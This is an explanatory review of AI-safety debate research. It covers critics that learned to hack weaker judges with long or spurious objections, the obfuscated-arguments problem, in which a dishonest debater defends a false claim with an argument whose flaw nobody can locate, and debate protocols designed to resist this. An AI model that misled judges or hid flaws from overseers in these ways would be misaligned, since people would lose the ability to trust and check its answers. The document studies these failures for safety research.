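All the successful debate runs limited the critic to 50, 100 or 150 words. In preliminary runs without a limit, the critiques grew much longer and the critic soon won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long criticisms. The proposer's accuracy also collapsed, according to a post about the work, also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. The researchers think this kind of judge hacking is probably the default result of debate training with current models, unless the rules restrict the players.

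The critic has a built-in advantage because it sees the solution before responding and can adapt its attack, while the proposer has to write a solution that will survive any attack. A word limit reduces this advantage, but it can also keep the critic from explaining a real mistake, since some take more than 150 words to explain.

Goldman distrusted quickness and smoothness because coaching can produce them. Training is more thorough than any lawyer's coaching, since the model practices thousands of times before the same judge and is adjusted after every verdict. It can also make dialectical superiority a less reliable cue, because a long list of objections, each aimed at some step in the solution, could pass for it. A novice watching the unrestricted critic might well have concluded that it was more expert than the proposer, even though the two were the same model.

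The researchers care less than Goldman's novice would about whether the critic is honest, because they ultimately want only the proposer's opening answer. They compare the critic to a highly motivated defence attorney, who argues the case regardless of the truth, and they say the method can work correctly even if the critic lies. Its lies do harm only if they distort the reward the proposer learns from.

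*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* discusses a second project, in which Wells and colleagues also trained a proposer and a critic on maths problems with a weaker judge. The proposer became more accurate, but the critic learned, to a limited extent, to mislead the judge with spurious objections, and the judge increasingly rejected correct solutions.

A hypothetical example shows how both can be true. Suppose the judge at first approves 80% of correct solutions and 40% of wrong ones. After the critic learns to condemn every solution, the judge approves 20% of the correct ones and 5% of the wrong ones. It now rejects most correct solutions, but a correct solution still receives more reward on average than a wrong one, so the proposer still has a reason to get the answer right. If both approval rates fell to zero, the proposer would have no signal to learn from. Long before that,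 the judge's verdicts would be too unreliable for an owner who wanted to check one particular payroll program.

The Google researchers attribute the difference between the two results to the models' starting abilities. The model that Wells and colleagues used could already solve most of their easier problems and tell good solutions from bad ones. The Google team think this led Wells and colleagues to handicap the model by restricting how long it could reason. In Google's experiment, the model still had plenty to learn about mathematics in both roles. This explanation is plausible, because a critic with little left to learn about finding mistakes can still improve its rhetoric. But the projects also used different models and rules, and Google's critic hacked its judge too when it could write at length.

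Another experiment suggests that the judge, more than the critic, is the bottleneck. The researchers froze the proposer and trained only the critic, this time with the correct answers. The critic learned to classify solutions reasonably well when rewarded for doing so correctly, but it improved only slowly when rewarded for getting the judge to reach the correct verdict. The judge's verdicts may have changed too rarely or too erratically for the critic to learn from them.

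### Does the critic need training too?

If training turns critics into bluffers, developers might prefer to train only the proposer. Researchers at Arcadia Alignment studied this in 2026 with a less demanding substitute for training, generating many speeches and selecting the ones that did best with the judge. For each question they collected 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 replies to each critique.

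They could then calculate what would happen if a debater drew n speeches at random, allowing repeats, and used the one that scored best. If there are N speeches and r is a speech's rank, with N for the best, the chance of using that speech is

(r/N)ⁿ − ((r − 1)/N)ⁿ.

With ten draws from 50 speeches, the best speech has a chance of 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%, of being drawn, compared with 2% for a single draw. Increasing n, the number of draws, therefore applies more pressure to win, and the researchers could increase it separately for the proposer and the critic.

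On programming problems, selecting solutions only for the judge's approval made them win more often but reduced their accuracy. Adding an ordinary critic reversed that loss. Selecting the critic's most successful critiques made essentially no further difference on programming problems, puzzles or formal proofs. Letting the proposer reply helped on programming problems and puzzles but hurt on proofs, where giving the proposer more room to think worked better than adding debate.

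The Google team inferred instead that the critic has to learn alongside the proposer, because some preliminary runs with critics that did not learn did no better than training with no critic. Both findings could be right. Selection works on one question at a time, so the proposer has no chance to learn, over thousands of problems, which mistakes a fixed critic always misses. Arcadia's researchers acknowledge this limit, and they used only 28 questions in their main analysis and judges that answered without reasoning. They found no benefit from selecting critics, but their data were too noisy to rule out a small one.

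### Tasks without an answer key

For competition maths, a critic with a strict word limit can keep a model honest enough to go on improving after a lone proposer would have started to get worse. But the researchers checked only final answers, and a model can reach a correct answer by bad reasoning. The judge also had to decide whether the final answer was right, so even if the critic exposed a false step, the judge might still have had to solve the problem, which removes much of the convenience of narrowing a debate to one step.

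Most of the work that developers want to supervise this way has no answer key, such as writing a well-argued research plan or maintainable code. A judge may find it much harder to tell a sound argument from a persuasive one in such work, and none of these training experiments included it. The judge and the debaters in the Google experiment were also similar kinds of model, and a human judge might have different weaknesses for a model to discover.

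People do have such weaknesses. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people read debates in which two models accused different suspects in a detective story. In most of the debates, the researchers had rewritten one side's arguments to be wordier, use more jargon, include fallacies or stress information the reader had already seen. Verdicts moved 8.6 percentage points towards the rewritten side, whether or not it was accusing the real culprit. No technique had a statistically significant effect by itself.

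Liu and colleagues did not train the debaters, but they kept only rewritten debates that had swayed at least one of six model judges and pushed none the other way. The 8.6 points therefore probably overstate the effect of ordinary bad style. Training may produce a larger effect, since a model rewarded by human verdicts could keep searching for techniques that work better.

The Google team suggest testing debate on tasks without an answer key by training a small model with a small judge and using a separate, much stronger model to estimate how good the answers really are. The stronger model must not share the small judge's weaknesses, or it would approve the same tricks.

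## The obfuscated arguments problem

Word limits can keep a critic from bluffing, but they don't help an honest critic who can't find the mistake. When OpenAI's researchers held debates between people, they found that a dishonest debater could often defend a false answer with a long argument in which neither side could locate the error, though both knew there was one. Barnes and Christiano published this finding in 2020 and called it the obfuscated arguments problem. The problem is serious for debate because the judge relies on the honest side to produce the rebuttal.

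### The tactic that survived the new rules

The debaters in these trials played the part of AI systems trying to win. In a 2021 interview with the podcast host Daniel Filan, Barnes said that "experiments" was a slightly strong word for this work, in which the rules kept changing.

The judges were online workers. Some early ones paid little attention, so the researchers began accepting only people who answered all five questions on a critical-reasoning test correctly and got at least one easy physics problem wrong. These judges could follow an argument but were unlikely to solve the puzzle themselves.

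None of the new rules stopped debaters from making long arguments with a mistake that nobody could find. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, a dishonest debater could make such an argument for every physics question they had been studying, including those about the icebergs, a circular train track and a ball on a string.

The researchers drew some of the dishonest arguments as trees, in which each claim rests on smaller claims below it. At the early branches they could not tell which half of the tree contained the mistake, and saw no easy way to find it except by checking every claim. This prevents the narrowing that debate depends on. In the debate about prime numbers, Bob could challenge Alice's figure of 76 because he knew the right figure was 75. Without that knowledge, he would have had to guess which half to attack.

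### What makes an argument obfuscated

On Barnes and Christiano's definition, an argument is obfuscated if:

- both debaters know that the conclusion is false
- a small number of flawed steps make the argument invalid
- the argument is too large for anyone to have much chance of finding a flaw by simply working through it
- neither debater knows where the flaws are

People often know that a conclusion is false without knowing what is wrong with the argument for it. If a long calculation gives an answer of 40 tins of paint for a small bedroom, you know it contains a mistake before you find it. In the same way, an expert may know from experience, or from a better argument for a different answer, that a physics argument contains a mistake. An honest debater in this position can truthfully say only that any one step has a small chance of being wrong.

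The problem also depends on whether an honest debater can defend a long, correct argument for a true conclusion when the opponent says it must contain a mistake but can't say where. The honest debater would like to answer, "You know this subject as well as I do, so if there were a mistake you would have found it." If the judge has good reason to believe this, the opponent's failure to find a mistake counts in the argument's favour. The problem arises when the honest debater can't convince the judge. The claim may be false, or the honest debater may not know whether it is true. The honest debater may also know it only through an intuition, built up over many examples, that no debate could convey to a layperson.

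### Two claims about RSA-2048

Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. Those primes are very hard to find, but quick tests can show that the number is not prime, and so must have smaller factors, without finding any of them.

Suppose the dishonest debater says that RSA-2048 has no prime factors other than itself. The debater picks some number X and makes two claims:

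1. RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X.
2. RSA-2048 has no prime factor above X, apart from itself.

If both claims were true, the number would be prime. The honest debater knows that it isn't, and so knows that at least one claim is false, but not which one. Anyone who could always tell whether the number had a factor below X could find a factor by trying an X in the middle of the possible range, keeping the half that contains the factor, and repeating. The smaller of the two primes has at most 1,024 binary digits, so about 1,024 answers would be enough. A debater who could reliably choose the right claim to attack could therefore factor RSA-2048.

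The dishonest debater picks X so that neither claim looks more doubtful than the other. The honest debater can then say only that each has about a 50% chance of being true and that they cannot both be true. Barnes and Christiano had already changed the rules to let debaters express this kind of dependence between answers. That change lets the honest debater describe the situation accurately, but it provides no way to choose which claim to examine next.

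*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) extends the example to many intervals. The dishonest debater divides the whole range into intervals and claims that each contains no prime factor. At most two of these claims are false, because there are only two prime factors. The opponent has no better strategy than checking every interval.

The honest debater also has an argument, which consists of the result of a primality test and a proof that the test is reliable. But the dishonest debater can reply to this proof just as the honest debater replied to the dishonest argument, by saying that one of its steps must be wrong but that it is too hard to work out which.

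Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat a real debate, because the two arguments look so different. The honest debater could probably persuade the judge that checking a proof is much easier than factoring a huge number, and that failing to find a mistake in the proof is therefore informative. Barnes also told Filan that the proof would not be very long. In a comment on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), Barnes added that mathematicians have concepts that let them quickly judge whether a proposed step in such a proof is right, but no comparable way to tell which interval contains a factor. The physics arguments were more worrying because the judge could not see any such difference.

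### Checking steps at random

Suppose a false conclusion rests on 1,024 steps, all of which must be right, and exactly one is wrong. If the debaters don't know where the mistake is, a judge might as well check steps at random. Twenty checks will find it with probability

20 / 1,024 ≈ 0.02,

or about 2% of the time. The judge would need 512 checks for an even chance and about 922 for a 90% chance.

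The debate about primes also covered 1,024 numbers, but Bob needed only ten splits to reach a false claim because he knew the correct totals. If there had been a single error and he had guessed which half to challenge each time, he would have reached it with probability (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. Doubling the length of the argument adds only one split for a debater who can tell which half contains an error, but it halves the chance of success for one who is guessing.

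Flaws are hard to find when an argument has many steps and few of them are wrong. If 100 of the 1,024 steps were wrong, 20 random checks would find at least one of them about 87% of the time. Barnes and Christiano conclude that we may be able to trust an argument only if it is small enough that a search would turn up a single flaw, or robust enough that its conclusion is wrong only if many of its steps are.

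Li and colleagues give an example of an argument that isn't robust. Suppose a judge will accept a social science claim if most of the 99 published papers on the subject are sound and support it. Alice says that exactly 50 meet both conditions. If she is wrong about even one, there is no majority, so Bob has to check all 50.

### Why an honest argument can look the same

A judge who knew that an argument was obfuscated could reject it, but the judge sees only a complicated argument, one debater who says it probably has no flaw, and another who says it probably has one somewhere. Checking individual steps is unlikely to settle the matter, because almost all the steps in an obfuscated argument are correct, as all of them are in an honest one.

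Suppose the judge thinks at first that the 1,024-step argument is equally likely to be entirely correct or to contain one mistake. After 20 random checks turn up nothing wrong, the probability that it is correct rises to

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.98) ≈ 0.505.

The judge has done 20 pieces of careful work and learned almost nothing about the conclusion.

Barnes and Christiano looked for other signs that might give an obfuscated argument away, but honest arguments may show them too. One possible sign was that the argument doesn't follow the reasoning by which anyone would have reached its conclusion. An honest expert's argument may not follow the expert's own reasoning either, because experts use shortcuts based on experience, which they have to defend or do without in front of a layperson. Another was that the argument is long and needs nearly every step to be right, which could also be true of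 honest arguments about the physics puzzles.

For comparison, the researchers laid out parts of two honest arguments. Each contained around 30 claims with less than half of its tree filled in. The debaters' largest disagreement about a final claim was between probabilities of about 100% and 96%. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident in a claim to favour the honest debater, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably too much to expect. A rough calculation shows why such small differences matter. If a conclusion depends on 30 independent claims all being true, it has a 74% chance of being right when each claim is 99% likely (0.99³⁰), but only a 29% chance when each is 96% likely (0.96³⁰).

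An expert may still suspect that something is wrong. Barnes told Filan that a dishonest argument in mechanics might look "a bit fishy", perhaps because arguments about energy are usually simpler than arguments about forces. In quantum physics, Barnes would have had no idea what a reasonable argument looks like. The judge in a debate of this kind never knows that either, and the honest debater may be unable to turn this suspicion into an argument the judge can check.

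The judge could distrust every long argument that a few mistakes would ruin. That would stop obfuscated arguments from winning, but the judge would also reject true conclusions that have no simpler defence. *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* describes a milder version, in which a debate can end undecided if neither side makes a complete and convincing case.

### How much less a judge can trust

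Irving and colleagues' theorem about PSPACE had suggested that debate could do much more. Barnes and Christiano had hoped that in practice debate could verify a conclusion whose full argument was too long for anyone to write out, as long as a person could understand each step.

That hope depended on debaters with unlimited computing power. If the debaters' computing power is limited, Barnes and Christiano expect to be able to trust only answers to questions in the class MA (Merlin–Arthur). For these questions, someone can write out a complete proof of manageable length, and an efficient checker can use some random choices to verify it with only a small chance of error. MA resembles NP, except that the checker may use randomness. Computer scientists believe that PSPACE is much larger than MA.

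The restriction removes much of the reason for holding a debate. Barnes and Christiano point out that if the debaters can write out the whole argument and there is enough computing power to check every step, developers could train a model to imitate a human checker and have it read everything.

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* gives an example of the lost efficiency. Suppose an AI system solves a problem in 1,000 steps that a person cannot judge, and each expands into 1,000 steps that a person can judge, so the full argument has a million steps. In a two-stage debate, one debater writes out the original 1,000 steps, the other debater, the critic, picks one, and the first debater expands only that one, for a total of 2,000 steps. But if neither debater knows which of the original 1,000 steps is false, the critic has to examine the full expansion of every one, which again means a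 million steps.

This affects much of what experts know. Barnes and Christiano think experts can justifiably be 90% confident in many more answers than they could defend in a reasonable time with an argument whose every step a layperson can verify. For example, an experienced engineer may recognise that a bridge is unsafe without being able to derive this from simpler facts.

An AI system may be in the same position. Barnes gave Filan the example of a rule of thumb that a model has learned because it worked throughout training. In principle, the model could defend the rule by reporting how well it did on each half of the training data, and the opponent could challenge whichever figure was wrong. In practice, neither debater would remember the results in such detail. The model may be right to rely on the rule, but it has no efficient way to show this in a debate.

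### What a missing rebuttal no longer shows

Suppose Marsh gives the council a 1,024-line calculation that concludes the bridge is safe. Okafor has inspected dozens of similar bridges and can tell that it isn't. Marsh can tell too, but his client is paying him to say otherwise. Neither of them knows which line is wrong. Okafor challenges 20 lines, and Marsh shows that each one is correct.

To the councillor, this looks like a clear case of dialectical superiority. Marsh has answered every objection, and Okafor could only repeat that there must be a mistake. The councillor would naturally infer that Marsh knows more, or at least that his calculation is sound, and both inferences would be wrong. If neither engineer could have found the mistake however much he knew, this pattern is equally likely whichever of them knows more, so her probability that Marsh is the better engineer should stay at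 0.5.

The debate judge's inference from a failed attack suffers too. The earlier illustration gave a true claim a 0.9 chance of surviving attack and a false one a 0.2 chance, so a surviving claim had a 0.82 chance of being true. Now suppose that the false claim rests on the 1,024-step argument. The critic finds the mistake 2% of the time. Otherwise the critic can offer only the sort of bad objection that also defeats a tenth of true claims. The false claim then survives with probability 0.98 × 0.9, or about 0.88, and the probability that a surviving claim is true is

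0.9 / (0.9 + 0.88) ≈ 0.51.

The judge began at 0.50, so the critic's failure carries hardly any information. If only half of false claims could be defended this way and the rest were as easy to expose as before, the judge would end at about 0.62. Training could make this worse, because a model rewarded for winning will learn to favour the false claims that critics fail to expose.

Goldman called dialectical superiority a "non-conclusive" indicator, so his account allows for this failure, but he does not seem to have foreseen it. The dangers he describes, polish and coaching, come from the speaker who appears to be winning. His discussion of arguments does not consider an honest and equally knowledgeable expert who has no rebuttal because nobody can find the flaw in the other side's argument.

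The omission may matter less in the disputes he had in mind. Two engineers at a hearing usually argue over a few dozen points, and if one of them suspects a mistake in a long calculation, the council can give him a month to look for it. But Barnes and Christiano note that mathematicians have sometimes accepted incorrect proofs for years, so time and expertise are not always enough to find a mistake.

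### Planted mistakes and floods of weak points

People sometimes describe any confusing argument as obfuscated, but some of the familiar tricks are different and easier to deal with.

A debater can flood an opponent with weak points. Suppose a debater makes 40 bad objections in ten minutes, and each takes a minute to refute. An opponent who also has ten minutes will leave 30 unanswered, despite knowing how to refute them all. A rule that narrows the debate to one claim of the opponent's choice solves this problem, because the opponent can refute any of them. The same rule does little against an obfuscated argument, where nearly every claim the opponent could choose is true.

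Another trick is to hide a mistake on purpose. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* gives the example of Robert Moses, who never held elected office but drafted New York laws whose wording gave him great power. The legislators who passed these laws did not realise how much power they were giving him. Moses knew which phrases mattered, and an equally able lawyer working against him might have found them.

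In the discussion of *Prover-Estimator Debate*, a reader asked about a similar case, in which one debater knows where the flaw is and the other doesn't. Irving replied that a debater should not be able to hide things from a similar model that can see its thoughts or context, although a stronger or very different model might. Such access doesn't solve the problem of obfuscated arguments, because the dishonest debater doesn't know where the flaw is either. Cross-examination fails for the same reason, since a copy of the dishonest debater can explain clearly and consistently what every step meant without revealing which one is false.

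Brown-Cohen and Irving give an example from programming that is closer to the real problem. A programmer submits a change that puts all the logic for a task into one giant function. A reviewer can be fairly sure it contains bugs but can't say where, and the programmer probably doesn't know either. If the shop owner's payroll program were written like this, the critic could honestly say only that it would probably go wrong for somebody. The owner might be better off than the physics judges, though, because running the program on made-up employees could expose a bug that nobody found by reading the code.

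### Earlier warnings and later experiments

The theoretical weakness was known before 2020. Barnes and Christiano say that Irving and others had pointed out several years earlier that the best play in a debate may take more computation than the debaters have, and Barnes told Filan that the original debate paper had already recognised this. The trials also showed that a dishonest debater could often create such a situation in an ordinary-language debate about physics, without anything as exotic as a 617-digit number.

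The evidence for this is only suggestive. Barnes told Filan that the researchers had not "robustly experimentally shown" that the tactic works. They had written some of these arguments, looked them over and judged that a person could get good at producing them with practice, but they had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) claim more firmly that obfuscation "emerged naturally" in the trials and that debates are likely to end up there in some settings. Their worry is reasonable, but it goes further than the trials can establish.

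Experiments with language models have not settled the question. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, note that earlier language-model debates did not address obfuscation. They trained debaters that settled into uninformative or exploitative strategies, but they started from a model with only about a billion parameters. A model that small may argue too poorly for its failures to show what a capable model would do.

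Irving wrote in 2025 that the experiments since the original paper had been "too underpowered in various ways" to detect the problem. The story debates fit this description. When judges chose the wrong answer, the researchers could often point to a passage that the honest debater should have quoted. These were not obfuscated arguments, because the refutation could be found. Most questions in other experiments were also short enough for a strong model to go through the whole answer.

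*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* reports a more encouraging result. The proposer became more accurate at maths, which would have been unlikely if it had mostly learned to win with arguments the critic could not fault. But solutions to competition problems are fairly short, and a critic that reaches a different answer has a good chance of finding the proposer's mistake. The training might go differently on a research plan that depends on hundreds of uncertain judgments.

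Barnes has since described ways the problem might be rare. Constructing an obfuscated argument for an arbitrary false claim may be difficult, and Barnes now finds it plausible that the general method suggested in 2020 doesn't work. Or debaters may usually be able to support what they know with a compact argument that a few errors would not overturn. The honest debaters in the physics trials could perhaps have relied more on independent lines of evidence.

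Barnes also thinks there are counterexamples. A model might learn to translate between two languages from separate texts in each, without seeing any translations. It could then translate a sentence correctly but have no short argument that the translation is right. A reply in the discussion of *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* suggests that a liar might still soon be caught in a contradiction, since a false translation has to fit with everything else in the language.

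Another contributor to that discussion suspects that weak versions of the problem are common. A model asked for the best available design may give the best one it has found so far while predicting that more work would probably turn up a better one. A critic with more computing time could often refute the model's answer by finding the better design. Factoring is harder because a search produces almost nothing useful until it finds a factor.

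To find out how common the problem is, Barnes wants experiments in which well-trained judges engage deeply with each debate and must reach the right answer very reliably. Most studies have tested only whether debate beats another method by a statistically significant margin. Debate could pass that test even if one false answer in ten rested on an argument that nobody could refute.

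## Debate rules designed to resist obfuscated arguments

An obfuscated argument wins because the honest debater has to point out a mistake that neither side can find. Researchers have designed three debate protocols to prevent this. Doubly-efficient debate makes a debater write out the whole argument in steps that people could judge. Prover-estimator debate lets the honest side give probabilities instead of locating the mistake. Li and colleagues' protocol lets the honest side win by showing the argument is too fragile.

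### Writing out every step

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, consider a model that drafts contracts. One misplaced comma can cost millions of dollars, but developers can't have lawyers read every contract the model writes in training. In doubly-efficient debate:

1. Alice writes out all the steps behind her answer, each simple enough for a person to judge.
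2. Bob points to one step that he says is wrong.
3. A person judges that step, and the verdict decides the debate.

An honest debater needs only slightly more computation than it takes to work through the argument once, even if the opponent has unlimited computing power. The number of human judgments doesn't grow with the length of the argument. In the original theorem by Irving and colleagues, the honest debater might have needed exponentially many steps.

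Bob can't get stuck the way the physics debaters did, because he can go through Alice's steps one at a time and predict how a person would judge each. Okafor might need weeks to check all 1,024 lines of Marsh's calculation, but a language model could do it quickly.

People don't all judge a step the same way, so in another version Alice predicts how often they would agree with her. Suppose she reviews the research on whether caffeine helps students learn and leaves out one study because of a clear flaw. She predicts 75% of people would see the flaw. If Bob disputes this, the developers ask a sample of people, and Alice wins if the share who agree with her is close enough to 75%.

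Small errors in such predictions can add up over a long argument, so this version needs a conclusion that isn't very sensitive to them. Even then, a fixed number of judgments can be a large number. If the probability of the final answer can shift by no more than the individual predictions do, the published protocol asks for

192 × 150² × ln 100 ≈ 20 million

judgments of the disputed step. The proof needs this number only to stay the same as arguments get longer, so a practical version would have to be far cheaper.

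The main drawback is that Alice has to write out the whole argument. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that the version people can check might be as long as all the text a model learned from, even if the model reaches its answer quickly by a rule of thumb. If Alice instead writes a shorter argument and expands only the step that Bob disputes, obfuscated arguments become a problem again, because Bob may not know which step to dispute.

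The same post explores a way around this. In the debate about RSA-2048, Bob could multiply two primes he chose himself and ask a fresh copy of Alice whether the product has a factor in a certain range. Bob knows the answer, so he can catch her if she pretends to know it too. But he needs test problems that look just like the real ones and whose answers he knows, and he can't feasibly make these for some kinds of problem.

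### Giving probabilities instead of finding the mistake

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the two debaters different jobs. Alice, the prover, breaks a claim into sub-claims. Bob, the estimator, only has to say how likely each one is to be true. A debate goes as follows:

1. Alice answers the question, and Bob gives a probability for the claim at issue. Alice gets a small reward if Bob's figure supports her answer.
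2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right, and divides the claim into sub-claims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the sub-claims, including any dependence between them.
4. A calculation shows what these probabilities imply about the original claim. If they differ from Bob's earlier figure in the direction Alice predicted, she gains by the size of the difference. If they differ in the other direction, she loses by the same amount.
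5. Alice picks one sub-claim, and steps 2 to 4 repeat.
6. A person judges the last claim, and Alice gains or loses according to how far Bob's probability was from that verdict.

Suppose Alice falsely claims that a bridge is safe, using a calculation in ten parts that must all be right. One part is wrong, and neither debater knows which. Bob says that each part has a 90% chance of being right but that exactly one is wrong, so the conclusion has no chance of being true. These figures are consistent, so Alice gains nothing from the comparison. If she then picks a part and says that 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 if the part is right and loses 0.9 if it is wrong. On average she gains

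0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.

She gets the same average if she says that 90% is too high. Hiding the flaw no longer helps her, because she now has to show where Bob is mistaken. Bob only has to describe the claims accurately, whereas the honest debater in the RSA-2048 example could do that but also had to choose one of the two claims to attack.

If Alice knew which part was wrong, she could pick it, say that 90% was too high, and gain 0.9. The protocol therefore relies on Bob knowing roughly what Alice knows.

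A dishonest Bob can also lose to an honest Alice. If he starts with a false probability, he must either keep lying until a person judges the last claim or contradict himself by switching to the truth earlier. Alice gains in both cases, and because later rounds carry larger rewards, her gain outweighs anything she lost before.

### What stability requires

Now suppose Alice's ten-part calculation is correct. Bob can still claim that exactly one part is wrong and give each a 90% chance of being right. He is completely wrong about the bridge but only 10 percentage points off on each part. If Alice divides a part into ten smaller ones, he can do the same and be off by only one point on each, and a third division reduces his error to a tenth of a point. Rewards would have to grow tenfold each round to make up for this.

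Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require the decomposition to be stable. It is ρ-stable (rho-stable) if, when each sub-claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong, however the errors are related. For the ten-part calculation, ρ is 10. If each part has a 1% chance of being wrong and no two errors occur together, the conclusion is wrong 10% of the time. If two-thirds of a large set of studies support a conclusion that needs only a bare majority, ρ is only about 4.

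The June 2025 version of the paper defined stability in terms of how likely each sub-claim was given the ones before it, which led to an error in its main theorem. Chen, Li and Xun found and corrected the error, and the July 2026 revision uses the definition above.

If Alice knows the answers to the sub-claims and has a stable argument, she does best by answering nearly all questions correctly. If she has only unstable arguments, she can expect to lose even when she is right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because the protocol can't distinguish a true unstable argument from a false one. They say stability is necessary for useful answers but not for safety.

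The guarantee also holds only on average over many questions, so Alice may still get away with a particular lie. The bound on Bob's computation includes a factor of 2³ᑫ when Alice makes q sub-claims, which is about 33,000 for five sub-claims and a billion for ten. She can therefore divide a claim into only a few parts at a time. Finally, the proof shows only that a suitable Bob exists. It constructs him using the correct answers, which developers won't have, so they would have to rely on training to find him.

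### Rejecting arguments that are too sensitive

Li and colleagues keep the division into sub-claims but give Bob a simpler task:

1. Alice answers the question, divides it into sub-claims and says which of them are true. Her answers must imply her conclusion under a rule that both sides accepted in advance.
2. Bob calculates how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in those answers. If the result is above a fixed limit, ρ, Alice loses at once.
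3. Otherwise Bob picks one sub-claim at random, favouring those that matter more to the conclusion, and Alice defends it in the same way.
4. After d rounds, a person judges Alice's answer to the last sub-claim.

Suppose again that a judge will accept a social science claim if most of 99 published papers are sound and support it. Alice says that 66 do, but in fact there is no majority. At most 49 can really support the claim, so she has misreported at least 66 − 49 = 17. If Bob picks one of her 66 papers at random, he has at least a 17/66 chance, or about 26%, of picking a misreported one. Ten separate picks would find at least one with a probability of about 95%:

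1 − (49/66)¹⁰ ≈ 0.95.

Bob needs no idea which papers are bad.

If Alice instead says that exactly 50 papers support the claim, a single misreported paper may decide the question, and checking one paper at random would find it only 2% of the time. But under these rules, Bob can show that one error would reverse the conclusion, and Alice then loses even if no one finds an error.

The measure of sensitivity comes from complexity theory, where it is called fractional block sensitivity. Bob gives each sub-claim a weight so that any set of errors large enough to reverse the conclusion weighs at least 1. The sensitivity is the smallest total weight that meets this condition. When Alice claims 66 papers, reversing the majority takes 17 errors, so each paper can have a weight of 1/17 and the total is 66/17, or about 3.9. When she claims 50, one error is enough, so each paper needs a weight of 1 and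 the total is 50. With a limit of 4, Alice could claim 66 papers but not 65, since 65/16 is slightly more than 4.

This quantity equals ρ in prover-estimator debate, so the two protocols can handle the same problems. Bob chooses each sub-claim with probability proportional to its weight, so if Alice's conclusion is false, he has at least a 1/ρ chance of choosing a sub-claim she answered wrongly.

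### The cost of several rounds

Most questions would need more than one division. To settle whether a paper is sound, Alice and Bob might have to argue about its methods and then about one of its measurements. Bob's chance of following an error is at least 1/ρ in each round, so after d rounds it is at least 1/ρᵈ. With a sensitivity of 4 and three rounds, that is 1/64. About 190 repetitions of the debate, each requiring one human judgment, would catch Alice with 95% probability. If she made 99 sub-claims at every level, checking everything would take 99³ judgments, or almost a million.

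When an argument is so fragile that all 99 sub-claims must be true, ρ is 99 and picking at random saves nothing over checking everything. The number of debates also grows quickly with depth. Even a sensitivity of 4 requires about a million debates after ten rounds.

These figures also assume that the judge never makes a mistake. If judges wrongly rejected 1% of true final claims, independently each time, an honest Alice would have about an 85% chance of losing at least one of the 190 debates. A single loss would then no longer prove that she had answered wrongly, so developers would have to look at how often she lost.

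Li and colleagues proved that honesty is a dominant strategy, meaning that each debater does best by being honest whatever the other does. An honest Alice who has a suitable decomposition always wins, and an honest Bob can catch a false answer with near certainty by repeating the debate. Both guarantees hold for each question separately. In prover-estimator debate, by contrast, Bob may have to adapt to a dishonest Alice's particular way of lying to defeat her, and he succeeds only on average. Li and colleagues expect dominant strategies to be easier to train, which is plausible, but they report no training experiments.

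They also proved that no protocol can do much better if it treats human judgment as a black box. This means that the debaters and the judge can find out what a person would say about a claim, but can't use any knowledge of how the person decides. With a sensitivity of at least 4 in each of three rounds, a protocol that reaches the right verdict at least 90% of the time needs at least

(1 − 2 × 0.1) × 4³ = 51.2,

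so 52, such answers. The reason is that for any plan for checking claims, some set of errors would reverse the conclusion and probably escape the checks. The count includes Bob's own predictions of what people would say. Doubly-efficient debate therefore doesn't escape the limit, because although a person judges only one step, Bob has to predict the verdict on all of them.

Complexity theorists have found much stronger protocols by using the internal workings of the checking program. Li and colleagues think doing the same with human judgment is implausible, because it would be like reading the code of human judgment. Chen, Kalai and Xi remove the second debater in *How to Avoid Debate* (2026). Li and colleagues explain that this method works if the computation tolerates errors in a small share of the human judgments, a special case of low sensitivity, or if the judgments have a certain algebraic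 structure.

### Losing because an argument is fragile

Under Li and colleagues' rules, Marsh could answer every question about his 1,024-line calculation and still lose, because Okafor can point out that one wrong line would ruin it. A councillor judging by dialectical superiority would have favoured Marsh.

Okafor's objection is a rebuttal in a broad sense, since it weakens Marsh's evidence. But Okafor doesn't say that any particular line of the calculation is wrong, and he could make the same objection to a perfect one. The councillor can therefore conclude from Marsh's defeat that he hasn't given her an argument she can rely on, but not that the bridge is unsafe or that Okafor is the better engineer. If she expects Marsh to use his most reliable argument, she can also infer that he probably doesn't have a better one.

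This kind of objection may be easier for a novice to assess than one about fatigue in welds. Without knowing any engineering or social science, she can see that 50 is barely a majority of 99, or that a chain of calculations fails if any step fails. But she still has to know what the conclusion depends on. Li and colleagues assume that both debaters accept the rule connecting the sub-claims to the conclusion, and that people can easily check it.

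### True conclusions with only fragile arguments

Commenting on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post on prover-estimator debate, Barnes objected that the protocol doesn't solve the original examples of the problem, where it was hard to stop obfuscated arguments without also rejecting long honest ones. Barnes pointed out that the stability condition excludes any argument in which errors can accumulate, such as a proof that needs every step to be right. Under the 2026 definition, such an argument can still qualify with a large ρ, but the debate then saves little or no work.

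Jacob Pfau of the UK AI Security Institute replied that many people who knew about obfuscated arguments had probably not understood the problem the way Barnes did. They may have thought that an honest Bob had no practical way to stop a false argument. If so, the result should change their minds, even though debate still cannot establish some true conclusions.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also defend the condition. They argue that if people can judge each step only roughly, we should distrust a conclusion that depends on many of those judgments being exactly right. That seems reasonable for a review of scientific papers but not for mathematics, where long chains of exact steps are normal. For mathematical sub-claims, they suggest requiring proofs that a program such as Lean can check, and using debate for the rest.

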